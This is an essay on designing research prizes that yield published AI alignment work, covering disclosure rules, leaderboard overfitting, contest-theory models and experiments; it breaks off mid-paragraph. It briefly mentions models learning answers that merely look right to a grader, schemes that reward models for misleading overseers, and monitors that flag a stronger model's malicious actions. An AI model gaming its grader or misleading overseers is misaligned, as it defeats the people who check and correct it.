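# Designing research prizes that produce published alignment research

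## What a research prize pays for, and what a leaderboard score leaves out

The ARC Prize is a yearly competition on visual reasoning puzzles. In 2024 the team MindsAI got the top score on its hidden test, 55.5%, but chose not to publish its method. Only entrants who published their methods could win money, so first place went to a team that had scored 53.5% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2024).

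A research prize is money or honour that a sponsor promises in advance for solving a stated problem or for producing the best entry. The sponsor may get a high score on a test in return. Or the sponsor may get reusable knowledge, meaning a method, result, failure or explanation that someone has published in enough detail for others to check it and build on it. From MindsAI's 55.5%, rival teams could learn that such a score was possible. From the winners' code they could learn how to get within two points of it. For a sponsor who wants research on AI alignment, the code is the better purchase, and the difficulty lies in writing rules that buy it. (ARC here stands for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the set of puzzles. The Alignment Research Center, which has the same initials, is unrelated.)

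### What counts as a result in alignment research

AI alignment research is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. Developers train modern systems on examples and rewards instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system that earns high reward may have learned something they didn't intend, such as giving answers that merely look right to the grader.

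A result in alignment research can be a proof, such as one showing that a training scheme makes honest answers the best strategy under stated assumptions. It can also be a counterexample that describes how a proposed scheme would reward a model for misleading its overseers. Other results are training methods that make an unwanted behaviour rarer, or measurements of how often a model shows it. A reported failure also counts if the report is detailed enough that the next team doesn't have to repeat the attempt.

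The results a prize might reward take very different amounts of work to check. A program can check a formal proof, and a careful reader can check a counterexample. Checking a training method or a measurement means running it again, which requires code and data. Failures are hard to reward because a good idea executed badly can produce the same poor result as a bad idea.

The forum writer OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, doubts that anyone can specify in advance what a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, should look like. OscarD is more hopeful about AI control, the study of how to limit the damage a model could do even if its aims were bad. For example, a sponsor could ask entrants to use a weak model to build a supervisor that flags a stronger model's malicious actions, with a minimum reliability and a maximum computing budget. Much of the rest of the field has no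 target that a test can score, so a sponsor who insists on one will get only the alignment research that is easy to score.

### Prizes, grants and patents

| | When the money comes | Who bears the risk of failure | What the researcher must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Before the work | The funder | Whatever the funder's terms require |
| Patent | After the work, from sales or licences | The inventor | A description of the invention |
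| Research prize | After the work, if it succeeds | The entrant | Whatever the prize rules require |

Paying afterwards means the sponsor does not have to guess who will succeed. Applicants know things about their own chances that they cannot easily prove. OscarD argues that prizes suit problems where the winner is hard to predict and a valid solution is easy to verify. A retroactive prize rewards work that researchers did before anyone announced the award.

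Entrants bear the financial risk of this arrangement. A researcher without savings may be unable to work for a year on the chance of winning, and one with savings may not want to, so OscarD suggests combining prizes with grants. Competition also discourages entrants from sharing early results, tools and dead ends, so teams repeat one another's work, including failed attempts. The sponsor doesn't pay directly for this duplicated work, which makes it easy to overlook.

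Patents disclose less than they appear to. An inventor must describe the invention but often leaves out the practical know-how that makes it work, and the patent restricts who may use what the inventor did describe. The sponsor of a prize writes the disclosure terms from scratch and can require full disclosure or none.

### Why science pays whoever publishes first

Economists start from the fact that sharing knowledge doesn't use it up. Once a theorem exists, a thousand more people can use it with no extra work beyond explaining it to them, so it is efficient to give it away. But whoever paid for the work cannot easily charge the people who copy it, and will hesitate to pay next time. Selling the idea privately is also hard, because a buyer wants to know what it is before paying, and then has little reason left to pay. An unaided market therefore produces too little knowledge. In *On Institutions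 That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) describe three remedies. Governments can do the research themselves and publish it, grant patents, or subsidise researchers who give up exclusive rights to what they find.

A scientist whose research is subsidised through a salary might do very little. The priority rule addresses this problem by giving credit to whoever publishes a discovery first. *Toward a new economics of science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994) analysed this reward by reputation, and Barba Navaretti and colleagues restate the reasoning. Funders cannot observe effort, so rewarding it would invite people to slack and claim they had worked hard, but peers can check a published success. Funders also cannot safely pay the runners-up, because once the winner has announced the result, a loser can copy it and claim to have been nearly there.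 The reward therefore ends up close to winner-takes-all. On its own, this would put the whole risk on the scientists, so universities also pay them a fixed wage, largely for teaching.

The priority rule has a further effect that matters more for prize design. A scientist gets the credit only by giving the discovery away, so the act of claiming the reward is also the act of disclosure. (It works less well for partial results, which scientists often hold back for fear that a rival will finish them. Holding back a result or method because it would help rivals or lose value is strategic withholding.)

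A leaderboard, a public ranking of entrants by their score on a test, breaks that link because an entrant can prove they came first without revealing their method. But a contest, unlike the priority rule, can also reward runners-up. If entrants submit their work before anyone sees the winner's, the organisers can tell who came second and can pay a split award, a prize divided among several entrants.

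### How a leaderboard works, and how entrants overfit it

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes the usual format of a leaderboard contest. The organisers publish a training set of questions with answers, and a test set of questions whose answers they keep secret. Entrants build a model on the training set and submit its answers to the test. The organisers score part of the test at once and post the result on the public leaderboard. They withhold the scores on the rest until the contest closes, then use them to decide the winner. In a stricter version, the final ranking uses a private test set whose questions entrants never see.

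The reason for the split is overfitting. A model overfits when it learns quirks of particular questions along with general patterns, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. An entrant can overfit a test without seeing the answers, because every score reveals a little about them.

Scoring many submissions on the same test questions would do little harm if entrants fixed all their submissions in advance. With k submissions and n test questions, the chance that any score is off by more than ε would be at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). By that formula, keeping every score within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 740 questions for one submission and only about 2,100 for a thousand. The guarantee fails once entrants use earlier scores to choose later submissions. Blum and Hardt note that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can then grow with the square root of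 the number of submissions.

In Blum and Hardt's attack, an entrant answers a set of yes-or-no questions by submitting several hundred lists of coin flips. Roughly half score a little above 50%, by luck. The entrant keeps those and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The combined list scores well above 50% on the public leaderboard but will average 50% on new questions. In the notebook *The Leaderboard Problem*, Hardt illustrates the same weakness with the Heritage Health Prize, a contest that ran from 2011 to 2013. Blum and Hardt propose posting a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, which hides the small fluctuations the attack relies on.

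### How a score can rise without new knowledge

The most familiar way a leaderboard score can mislead is through tuning to the test. A contestant on Kaggle, the main platform for such competitions, gives a small example in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026). The submission with the best public score, 0.856, fell to 0.832 on the private part of the test, while the one with the best private score, 0.860, had ranked in the middle on the public part. Choosing by public score would have meant discarding the better model. In *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026), an entrant in a contest on muscle ultrasound images similarly reports that gains of more than about 0.01 in the public score tended to carry over to the private score, but smaller gains did not.

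How much harm tuning on the test set does in general is less clear than textbooks suggest. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) trained 36,000 models across five benchmarks and compared choosing their settings on separate validation data with choosing them on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but often by less than the noise from other sources, and the ranking of models barely changed as long as everyone did it. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of over a hundred Kaggle competitions that also found little severe overfitting. These results are reassuring for anyone comparing methods broadly, but less so for a prize, where a fraction of a point near the top can decide who gets paid.

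Allouah and Duchi also give a reason to doubt that the good record carries over to tests with several criteria. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions each. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, 48.5% of trials on average gave the attacker a false first place, meaning one that disappeared on fresh questions. When it revealed task-by-task results for every entry that no earlier one had clearly beaten, the figure was 95.2%. They leave open how often ordinary developers reach a false first place by accident. An alignment contest might well score honesty, harmlessness and usefulness separately, and would then be more exposed to this problem.

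Entrants can also gain points by combining existing models. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the best single entry solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but Chollet and colleagues found that 49% of the tasks had been solved by at least one team. Pooling the entries could thus have more than doubled the record with no new idea, though 49% is a ceiling, since a real combination must still pick the right answer from its members' guesses. Some combinations do reflect a useful finding. By 2024 researchers had noticed that two families of methods solved noticeably different tasks. Others can use that finding, and it would hold even if nobody had entered the combination in a contest.

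The remaining route is to test many variants in private and report only the best. Suppose a developer tests ten models on 100 questions, and each model would get half of all possible questions right. Chance alone typically moves each score by about five points either way. If these variations are independent, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average, and a developer who reports only that score will appear to have made progress.

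*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) looked for this practice on Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which members of the public ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The Arena turns the votes into scores by giving each model a strength π, such that model A beats model B with probability π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). The researchers assembled data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected contests from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them, a method they acknowledge is approximate. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google.

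Researchers found in a simulation that testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. They also submitted real models to the leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model, submitted under different names, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

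LMArena, which runs the Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, a number Singh and colleagues chose. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. It added that any provider may test variants, and that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

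The point about the simulation is fair, and the true gain may be closer to the operators' figure. The point about margins of error is weaker, because although identical copies differ only by noise, a developer who picks the highest scorer afterwards benefits from that noise. New votes gradually remove this advantage, but a prize with a closing date has no such correction unless its organisers rescore the entries on a new test. As of 30 April 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let providers test several variants and see the results privately, but Arena marks a score as preliminary until enough votes have come in after release.

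Private testing also gives a developer more of the public's questions to train on. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training material drawn from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena questions, the win rate against a reference model rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and is not the Arena itself, which makes the experiment weaker evidence about the live ranking. Many of the researchers also disclose that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena. Still, general improvement doesn't easily explain why scores rose on one test and not the other.

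### Disclosing a score and disclosing a method

Prize rules can require different kinds of disclosure. Status disclosure means telling entrants how far their rivals have got, without revealing their methods. Method disclosure means revealing how someone reached a result, through code, proofs, data or a full description.

The transistor shows that status disclosure alone can be valuable. Bell Laboratories made the first one in December 1947 and kept it secret for about seven months. Barba Navaretti and colleagues cite an estimate that perhaps twenty-five organisations could have built one just from knowing it was possible. News that the device worked would have been status disclosure, while the paper that its inventors, John Bardeen and William Brattain, then published in the *Physical Review* was method disclosure.

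It also matters when entrants disclose their methods. With intermediate disclosure, they do so while the contest is still running. OscarD's proposal to award smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners share their findings, would produce this kind of disclosure. Such a payment during a contest is called a milestone prize. With final disclosure, entrants share their methods only after entries close. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives the rules of the 2025 ARC Prize, which combined final disclosure with a live public leaderboard. Each submission's score on 120 hidden tasks appeared on the leaderboard immediately, but entrants learned their score on another 120 only after the contest, once they had released their solutions.

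Disclosure at the end of a contest comes too late to prevent duplicated effort in that contest, but it can help entrants in the next one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that the team that won in 2025 built on the entry the 2024 winners had released.

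## What contest theory says about splitting prizes, revealing progress and keeping methods secret

The 2025 ARC Prize let entrants follow one another's scores throughout the contest but kept their methods secret until the end. Economists have studied when a sponsor should reveal such information, how many prizes to offer and how many entrants to admit. In their formal models, each entrant decides whether more work is worth the chance of winning, and the sponsor chooses the rules with those decisions in mind. Their recommendations often conflict, usually because they make different assumptions about what entrants know or what the sponsor wants.

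### A problem that may have no solution

Entrants in a research contest may not know whether anyone can solve the problem. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) analyses contests in which entrants learn about this from their own failures and from news of their rivals. The sponsor chooses when to disclose successes and how to divide the prize. In a public contest, the sponsor announces every success immediately, while in a hidden contest, the sponsor announces nothing until the deadline. The prize can go entirely to the first entrant who succeeds, or in equal shares to everyone who succeeds by the deadline.

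Halac and colleagues explain the differences using an example with two entrants and two rounds. Each entrant can make one attempt per round, and the sponsor needs only one success. To put illustrative numbers into their formulas, suppose the problem has an even chance of being solvable, and each attempt at a solvable problem succeeds half the time. The prize is 100 and an attempt costs 10.2.

The first attempt is clearly worth making. It succeeds with probability 0.25, and a success brings 75 on average because half the time the rival succeeds in the same round and the two split the prize. The expected winnings from the attempt are therefore 18.75.

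Suppose the contest is public and winner-takes-all, and both first attempts fail. Each entrant learns that the other failed, and the chance that the problem is solvable drops from 50% to 20%. (The probability that the problem was solvable and both attempts failed was 0.125, and the probability that it was unsolvable was 0.5, so the new chance is 0.125/0.625, or 0.2.) A second attempt now succeeds with probability 0.1, so it is worth 7.5 if the rival also tries again and 10 if the rival stops. Both values are below the attempt's cost of 10.2, so both entrants quit. The problem is therefore solved only if someone succeeds in the first round, which has a 37.5% chance.

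If the contest is hidden, an entrant who has failed knows only about that one failure. The problem is still solvable with probability one third, and the chance that the rival has already solved it is one in six. Under winner-takes-all, a rival's success would mean that the prize is gone. Under equal sharing, it would mean that the problem is solvable and half the prize is still available, so a second attempt would be worth 25. If the rival has not solved it, a second attempt would be worth 7.5. The expected value is therefore (1/6 × 25) + (5/6 × 7.5), or about 10.42. Both entrants try again, and the chance of a solution rises to 46.9%.

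| Contest | Worth of a second attempt if the rival also continues | Is it worth 10.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Public, winner-takes-all | 7.5 | No |
| Public, equal sharing | 7.5 | No |
| Hidden, winner-takes-all | 6.25 | No |
| Hidden, equal sharing | 10.42 | Yes |

(The figures for the public contests assume that both entrants tried and failed in the first round.)

Hiding successes and sharing the prize help only in combination. Hiding successes keeps entrants from learning that everyone else has failed too, which would discourage them. But the possibility that a rival has succeeded encourages an entrant only if there would still be money to win. Sharing the prize without hiding successes doesn't encourage an entrant who knows that their rival has failed too. It also tempts entrants to wait for somebody else to find out whether the problem is solvable.

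The extra persistence leads to some duplicated effort. The hidden contest produces 3.5 attempts on average, compared with two in the public winner-takes-all contest, and an average of 0.25 of those 3.5 attempts come after the rival has already succeeded. The example also works only in a narrow range, when an attempt costs between 7.5 and 10.42. If an attempt cost less, both entrants would carry on in the public winner-takes-all contest too, and the sponsor would get the same 46.9% chance of success with less duplicated effort. If it cost more, hidden sharing could not keep both entrants working.

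In the full model, any number of entrants can stop work at any moment. Let λ be the rate at which work on a solvable problem produces a success, w the prize and c the cost of work per unit of time. With two entrants, hidden equal sharing beats public winner-takes-all exactly when λw/2 > c, that is, when an entrant who knew the rival had already succeeded would still work for half the prize. With N entrants, λw/N > c is enough. For the cases in between, Halac and colleagues find that the best rule is to share the prize equally and announce successes only once, when a set number of entrants have succeeded. That result covers contests in which an earlier success never earns less than a later one.

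They also identify conditions under which the ordinary public winner-takes-all contest is best, such as when everybody already knows the problem is solvable, or when entrants' approaches are so unrelated that teams learn nothing from each other's failures. Both conditions matter for alignment. The case for hiding progress is strong when several teams are trying variants of the same training method, because silence from the others is discouraging. It is much weaker when one team is looking for a proof and another is building a monitoring system.

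The result is easy to misread as an argument for keeping methods secret. Halac and colleagues compare rules for status disclosure only, and their entrants never see how a rival succeeded. A sponsor could keep successes quiet until the deadline and then publish every winning method. The model also treats a second success as worthless, whereas a second alignment method that works for different reasons would be valuable, both as a check on the first and as a fallback. Halac and colleagues note that if the sponsor wanted a success from every entrant, public equal sharing would sometimes be best. (Experimenters have since tested the model's predictions in the laboratory.)

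Publicity can have the opposite effect when nobody doubts that the task is possible. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (Hinnosaar, 2019) models a contest in which entrants act one after another and the sponsor decides when to reveal earlier entrants' effort. Each extra disclosure raises total effort. With three entrants and a chance of winning proportional to effort, total effort is 67% of the prize's value with no disclosure, 75% if the sponsor reveals the first entrant's effort, and 79% if everyone sees everything. Early entrants work harder to discourage later ones, who respond by doing less. This may suit a sponsor who wants one team to work very hard, but probably not one who wants several teams to pursue different ideas, since the last entrant does least when everything is public.

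### How many prizes and how many entrants

In Halac and colleagues' model, all entrants are equally able. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, asked how to divide a fixed sum when entrants have different costs of effort, known only to themselves. According to Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir's summary in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, a single prize is best if the cost of effort rises in proportion to effort or more slowly. Several prizes may be better if each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. In that case, a bigger first prize draws little extra effort from the strongest entrants, who are already working near their limit, while a second prize gives weaker entrants something to aim for.

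The second assumption seems closer to how research works. For a team with a fixed number of people, the sixtieth hour of work in a week is much harder than the tenth. The usual advice to concentrate the money on one winner therefore rests on an assumption about effort that a sponsor of alignment research has little reason to make.

Several models support limiting entry. In Taylor's *Digging for Golden Carrots* (1995), entrants pay for research in each period and receive a result of random quality, and the best result at the deadline wins. According to Bimpikis and colleagues, the main finding is that free entry can lead everyone to do little work, so charging an entry fee may be worthwhile. When there are many competitors, another period of research only slightly improves each one's chance of winning. Taylor assumes that all entrants draw from the same known distribution of results, so a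 newcomer in the model cannot bring a kind of idea that the others lack.

Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, found that the best number of contestants is two for a large class of research tournaments. They proposed auctioning the places, assuming that the most capable researchers would bid the most. Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, also found that two is best for a set of procurement problems, and that the sponsor should handicap the stronger contestant if the two are unequal.

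Sponsors can also run a contest without a fixed end date. Benkert and Letina (2020), in *Designing dynamic research contests*, revisited Taylor's setting and found that the sponsor does best by choosing when to stop the contest and paying the prize then. This assumes the sponsor can recognise a good enough result when it arrives.

Since these papers appeared, AI has made it much easier to enter a contest. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) begin *When Everyone Can Submit* with the sharp rise in competition on Kaggle and the freelance platform Freelancer after the release of ChatGPT, and the work of judging so many entries. In their model, the organiser ranks all n registrants by ability, admits the top m and announces the score of the best person left out. The admitted entrants then choose how well to perform. The effort this takes rises in proportion to performance and falls with ability.

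Winner-takes-all is the best prize rule in this setting. An organiser who wants the best single entry should shortlist exactly two people. In a large field, their best entry will be 4/3 as good as the best entry in an open contest. The length of the shortlist doesn't affect the total performance of all entrants.

In a large field, the people at the top are almost equally able, and each performs up to roughly the value of the prize times their chance of beating everyone else on the shortlist. For the best of m people on the shortlist, that chance averages m/(2m − 1), which is two thirds for a shortlist of two, 53% for a shortlist of ten and close to one half for a very long one. The best performance is therefore about a third higher with a shortlist of two than with a very long one. The average chance of winning across the whole shortlist is 1/m, so the total across m people always comes to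 one prize's worth of performance.

Ranking contestants by ability is the weak point for research prizes. Liu and colleagues suggest using résumés and past results, and report that their conclusions hold even with some error in the assessment. But a sponsor who can already tell who will do the best work could give that person a grant. Past results are also least informative about people from outside the field, who have no record in it. For an alignment prize, a shortlist makes more sense for saving judges' time than for finding the best idea. The sponsor could use it to screen short proposals instead of people.

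In other models, the best number of entrants is higher or lower than two. In a numerical example from Halac and colleagues, where the problem is 95% likely to be solvable, a hidden contest with equal sharing is most likely to succeed with three entrants. With as many as 13 entrants, it is still more likely to succeed than a public winner-takes-all contest. The number of entrants doesn't affect the chance of success in the public contest, because a larger group reaches the same level of discouragement sooner.

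A sponsor who leaves entry open must also decide whether to publish who has entered. In *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2026) compared contests where entrants learn how many others have entered and how much each values the prize with contests where they don't. When individuals compete, disclosing this information always lowers expected total effort. When teams compete, telling members about their own teammates raises it, because they can then agree on who should do the work. Telling everyone about every team can raise or lower it. The model assumes that the largest effort always wins and that a team performs as well as its best member. The assumption about teams fits a contest for a single clever idea better than one for a large piece of software.

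### When a team will publish its method

So far the sponsor has been deciding what to announce, but usually only the entrants know how they got their results. Suppose the rules pay only those who publish. A team that has won will publish if

prize + credit > value of secrecy.

Credit is the reputation a team gains by publishing, measured as the amount of money it would accept instead. The value of secrecy is what the team expects to earn by keeping its method secret, for instance by selling it or by entering the next contest with a head start. MindsAI presumably valued secrecy more than the prize and the credit combined when it kept its 2024 ARC Prize method secret.

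The inequality implies that a larger prize changes the decision only for teams that were close to indifferent. A company that expects to earn millions from a secret method will not publish it for a hundred thousand dollars. Repeating a contest every year also makes secrecy more valuable, because an unpublished method is an advantage in the next round. Changing the task between years would reduce that advantage, but would also make results harder to compare.

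While the contest is still running, a team has more to lose, because its rivals can use what it reveals. It will publish if

milestone prize + credit > fall in its chance of winning × final prize.

Credit here means only the extra credit a team gets by publishing now rather than after the contest. It may be large if a rival is likely to publish the same idea first.

In an invented example, a team is competing for a single final prize of $500,000. It thinks it has a 40% chance of winning if it keeps its method secret and a 25% chance if it publishes, so publishing lowers its expected winnings by $75,000. The sponsor offers a $50,000 milestone prize for publishing, and the team values the extra credit at $10,000. The total of $60,000 is less than $75,000, so the team keeps its method secret. A $70,000 milestone prize would raise the total to $80,000, and the team would publish.

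The sponsor could get the same effect by splitting the final prize. Suppose the sponsor divides the $500,000 into $250,000, $150,000 and $100,000 for the first three places. The team's chances of winning those places are 40%, 25% and 15% if it stays silent, and 25%, 30% and 20% if it publishes (again invented). Publishing then lowers its expected winnings from $152,500 to $127,500, a loss of $25,000 instead of $75,000. The loss is smaller because a team that slips from first place to second still wins money, so the original $50,000 milestone prize more than covers it.

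Splitting a prize makes it cheaper to persuade entrants to publish, an advantage that models of effort omit. If the cost of effort is proportional to effort, splitting also makes entrants work less, but a sponsor who wants reusable knowledge may prefer somewhat less work if everyone can see it.

The number of entrants also affects how much a team risks by publishing, since it can lose no more than its existing chance of winning. If twenty equal teams compete for $500,000, each has a 5% chance, so publishing can reduce its expected winnings by at most $25,000. A clear leader has more to lose and is the hardest to persuade, and it usually also has the most useful method. A milestone prize open to everyone may therefore attract many disclosures from mid-ranked teams and none from the leaders. Still, open entry gives the typical entrant less to lose by publishing, which is a reason to hesitate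 before following the advice to admit only two teams.

The second inequality treats each team's decision separately. If every team that wants a milestone prize must publish on the same date, a team gives away its own method but receives those of its rivals, so its chance of winning may hardly fall. The leader still gives away more than it gets, so a common date reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The ARC Prize's milestone rules are an example of paying for disclosure during a contest.

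### When rivals reveal partial results unprompted

Economists have modeled versions of this decision for two-stage projects in which a team can finish the first stage without telling anyone. In the model of Bimpikis and colleagues, two entrants compete without knowing whether the first stage is possible. News that one has finished it encourages the other by proving that the stage is possible, but also discourages them by showing that they are behind.

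They compare three designs with the same expected budget. A live leaderboard spreads good news immediately, but it also discourages people quickly when it stays empty. A single grand prize with no interim news makes it more likely that somebody finishes, but finishing takes longer. Their preferred design begins with a silent period, after which the sponsor announces any progress so far and pays a milestone prize for it. This design always beats the live leaderboard, provided the final prize is big enough to keep the trailing entrant competing. It beats the grand prize when the first stage is unlikely to be possible and the second is very long.

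If only the entrant knows that the first stage is complete, the sponsor has to pay for the report. Let R be the milestone prize, q the chance that the rival has also finished the stage, and L the value that the entrant would lose by alerting a rival who has not. Two rivals who have both finished share the milestone prize, so its expected value is R(1 − q/2). Bimpikis and colleagues' condition for reporting then simplifies to

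R(1 − q/2) ≥ (1 − q)L.

If the rival has certainly not finished the stage, the milestone prize must be at least L. If there is an even chance that the rival has finished, two thirds of L is enough, because the entrant has less of a lead to protect. This is the same comparison as in the second publishing inequality, except that the entrant in this model reveals only that it has finished the stage and keeps the method secret. A sponsor who also wants the method would have to cover a larger loss.

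Entrants will sometimes report progress without being paid to. Bimpikis and colleagues also consider the end of a contest, when everybody knows that the goal is within reach and the trailing entrant would quit if it learned that its rival was ahead. The leader then has a strong incentive to announce its progress at once. The sponsor would rather keep both entrants working, so these voluntary reports may not help the sponsor.

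Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, looked at two rival teams that can disclose the method itself, which lets the other team go straight to the second stage. The first to disclose a first-stage solution earns a reward, which the two share if the rival has also found one. Each team discloses a solution it finds early, withholds one it finds later, and gives up if it has found nothing by a certain date.

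A team that solves the first stage early has reason to publish and claim the reward right away, because its rival will keep working for a long time and may well find the solution too. Later, the rival is close to giving up, and publishing would keep it from quitting and give it an even chance at the second reward. A team that stays quiet at that point may soon be the only one working on the second stage.

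In Song and Zhao's numerical example, the first stage is worth 1 and the second 0.2. Teams disclose anything found before time 0.103, withhold anything found between 0.103 and 0.294, and then quit. Lowering the cost of research from 0.8 to 0.2 moves the two dates to 1.346 and 1.537, but the period of withholding stays the same length, about 0.19. Their formula for that length is

ln[H(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁H − p₂μ)] / (H + μ),

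where p₁ and p₂ are the two rewards and H and μ are the rates at which teams solve the two stages. Their example sets H at 1 and μ at 0.5. Raising the second reward from 0.2 to 1 would lengthen the period of withholding to about 0.92, provided that teams stay in the contest that long. So a sponsor who puts most of the money into the final prize gives teams more reason to sit on what they find along the way.

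Song and Zhao also find that two competitors can be worse than one. When research has the higher cost, two rivals together spend 0.588 units of time on the first stage before giving up, while a single team would spend 0.693. Each rival quits too soon because it worries that the other has secretly finished. With the lower cost, the two rivals together spend more time than a single team would, 3.074 units against 2.996. Song and Zhao judge the outcome by the chance that somebody completes the project and ignore the cost of the research, so their finding favours a single team only on that measure.

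A team that is behind and can choose whether to reveal its progress has good reason to keep it secret, even when the sponsor would like the leader to know. In Chen and Liu (2025), *Chasing Contests*, the leader has already made one of two necessary breakthroughs but tends to put off work, while the chaser has made none. The organiser decides whether to announce the chaser's first breakthrough. An announcement makes the leader start work sooner, which makes the chaser's second breakthrough less likely to win. Chen and Liu show that the chaser never gives up earlier when the organiser withholds the news. The effect on the leader is ambiguous in general, but in their numerical examples the leader starts earlier under public announcements if the deadline is not too short.

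### Dead ends that nobody reports

A team that discovers an approach doesn't work has information its rivals could use, but usually gets no reward for sharing it. Akcigit and Liu (2013) modelled the consequences in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*. Two firms begin on a risky line of research, which will end in either a valuable discovery or a dead end. A less valuable but certain alternative is also available. Successes are public, but neither firm can see which line the other is working on or whether it has hit a dead end.

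A firm that finds the first line of research is a dead end switches to the second and tells nobody, because it has the second to itself while its rival is stuck on the first. The rival then duplicates the firm's work, searching for something the firm already knows isn't there.

The secrecy also causes a less obvious problem. Each firm knows that the other would have announced a success, so a long silence suggests that the other has found a dead end and moved on. If the chance of a good outcome starts at μ₀ and the rival produces results at rate λ, then after t months without news it has fallen to

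μ₀ / (1 + (1 − μ₀)λt).

In Akcigit and Liu's numerical example, based on drug development, the slower firm initially gives the risky line of research a 17% chance of success, and its rival's discovery rate is 6.5% a month. After 36 months without news from the rival, that chance has fallen to about 6%, and the slower firm abandons the line. The line may still be good, since the rival may simply have found nothing yet. If the firms shared their dead ends, silence would mean only that neither had finished, and neither would leave early.

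In the same example, the slower firm spends an average of 9.6 months repeating work that its rival knows to be useless, and the faster firm spends 11.4 months. Research spending per successful risky drug averages $499 million, compared with $382 million if the firms shared what they knew. These figures come from a simulation of two firms, so they show how such losses can arise but don't measure them in any real industry.

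In the model, the firms would still hide their dead ends even if the alternative line were worth only one dollar more than it cost, and the loss would be $19.3 million, or 12% of the value that full cooperation would have produced. In practice, courtesy or a little professional credit would outweigh a dollar, so this result mostly shows that hiding dead ends can greatly harm others for very little private gain.

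A small payment might therefore be enough to get a firm to report a dead end. Akcigit and Liu propose an intermediary to whom either firm can report one, after which the other firm owes it a fixed sum. When the alternative research line is worth a dollar, payments of about 50 cents to the slower firm and 20 cents to the faster one are enough. When it is worth $10 million, the slower firm needs $4.7 million and the faster one $1.8 million, and the payments recover about $22 million. The slower firm needs more because it faces a stronger competitor on the alternative line after reporting.

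A prize sponsor could act as the intermediary and pay for reported failures out of the prize fund, but verifying them would be difficult. Akcigit and Liu assume that a firm can prove it has reached a dead end, as a chemist might by showing that a compound is toxic. In alignment research it is harder to tell a bad idea from a badly executed one, and a sponsor who paid for every failure would receive many that took little effort. Requiring code and records of each run would help, but someone would have to check them. It may be cheaper to pay only for failures on a short list of approaches that several teams are known to be trying.

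Patent law has the same gap. Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki point out in *Rewarding Failure* that it lets inventors profit from successful research but treats unsuccessful research as waste, even though a failed attempt can improve the odds for whoever tries next.

### Readers outside the contest

In all of these models, information matters because it affects the other contestants. In Halac and colleagues' model, the sponsor gets a fixed benefit from the first success and nothing from anything else entrants learn. Song and Zhao count the help a published solution gives to one rival. Hinnosaar compares eight objectives a sponsor might have, including total effort, the highest effort and the contestants' own welfare, and none of them depends on what anyone outside the contest learns.

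For alignment research, this leaves out most of the benefit. An explanation of why a model misleads its overseers may be most useful to developers who never entered the contest, or to researchers who start work on the problem five years later. A team deciding whether to publish considers their gain only to the extent that it earns the team credit.

Counting the benefit to outsiders changes how much a sponsor should be willing to pay. In the invented example above, the team stood to lose $75,000 by publishing during the contest. That loss is a transfer, because the sponsor still awards the $500,000 and a rival now has a better chance of receiving it. The benefit to outsiders adds to the total value. If the method would save other researchers $200,000 worth of work, a milestone prize of $70,000 is worth paying, even if publishing does nothing to improve the winning entry.

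The models also treat effort as a single quantity, all of which goes into winning. Explaining a result takes separate work, such as tidying code, running experiments to show which part of a method matters, and writing up what failed. A team that only has to publish to get paid has little reason to do more of this than the rules require. It might release thousands of lines of code that reproduce its score and leave others to find out why the code works. A sponsor who wants the explanation therefore has to judge and reward it separately from the score, and none of these models covers how well judges would do that.

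## Experiments that varied disclosure rules and prize splits

Experimenters can test the predictions of contest models by putting similar people under different rules. One pair of researchers varied when entrants' code became public, another varied whether entrants heard about each other's failures, and a third varied the number of prizes.

### Publishing everyone's code during the contest

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports the most direct test of intermediate disclosure. The test was a two-week contest on TopCoder, a platform for programming competitions, and 733 members signed up before learning what the problem was. Slightly under half were professionals and the rest were students. The problem, which came from Harvard Medical School, was to write a program that identifies which gene segments make up each of 100,000 genetic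 sequences. An automatic test scored every submission on accuracy and speed.

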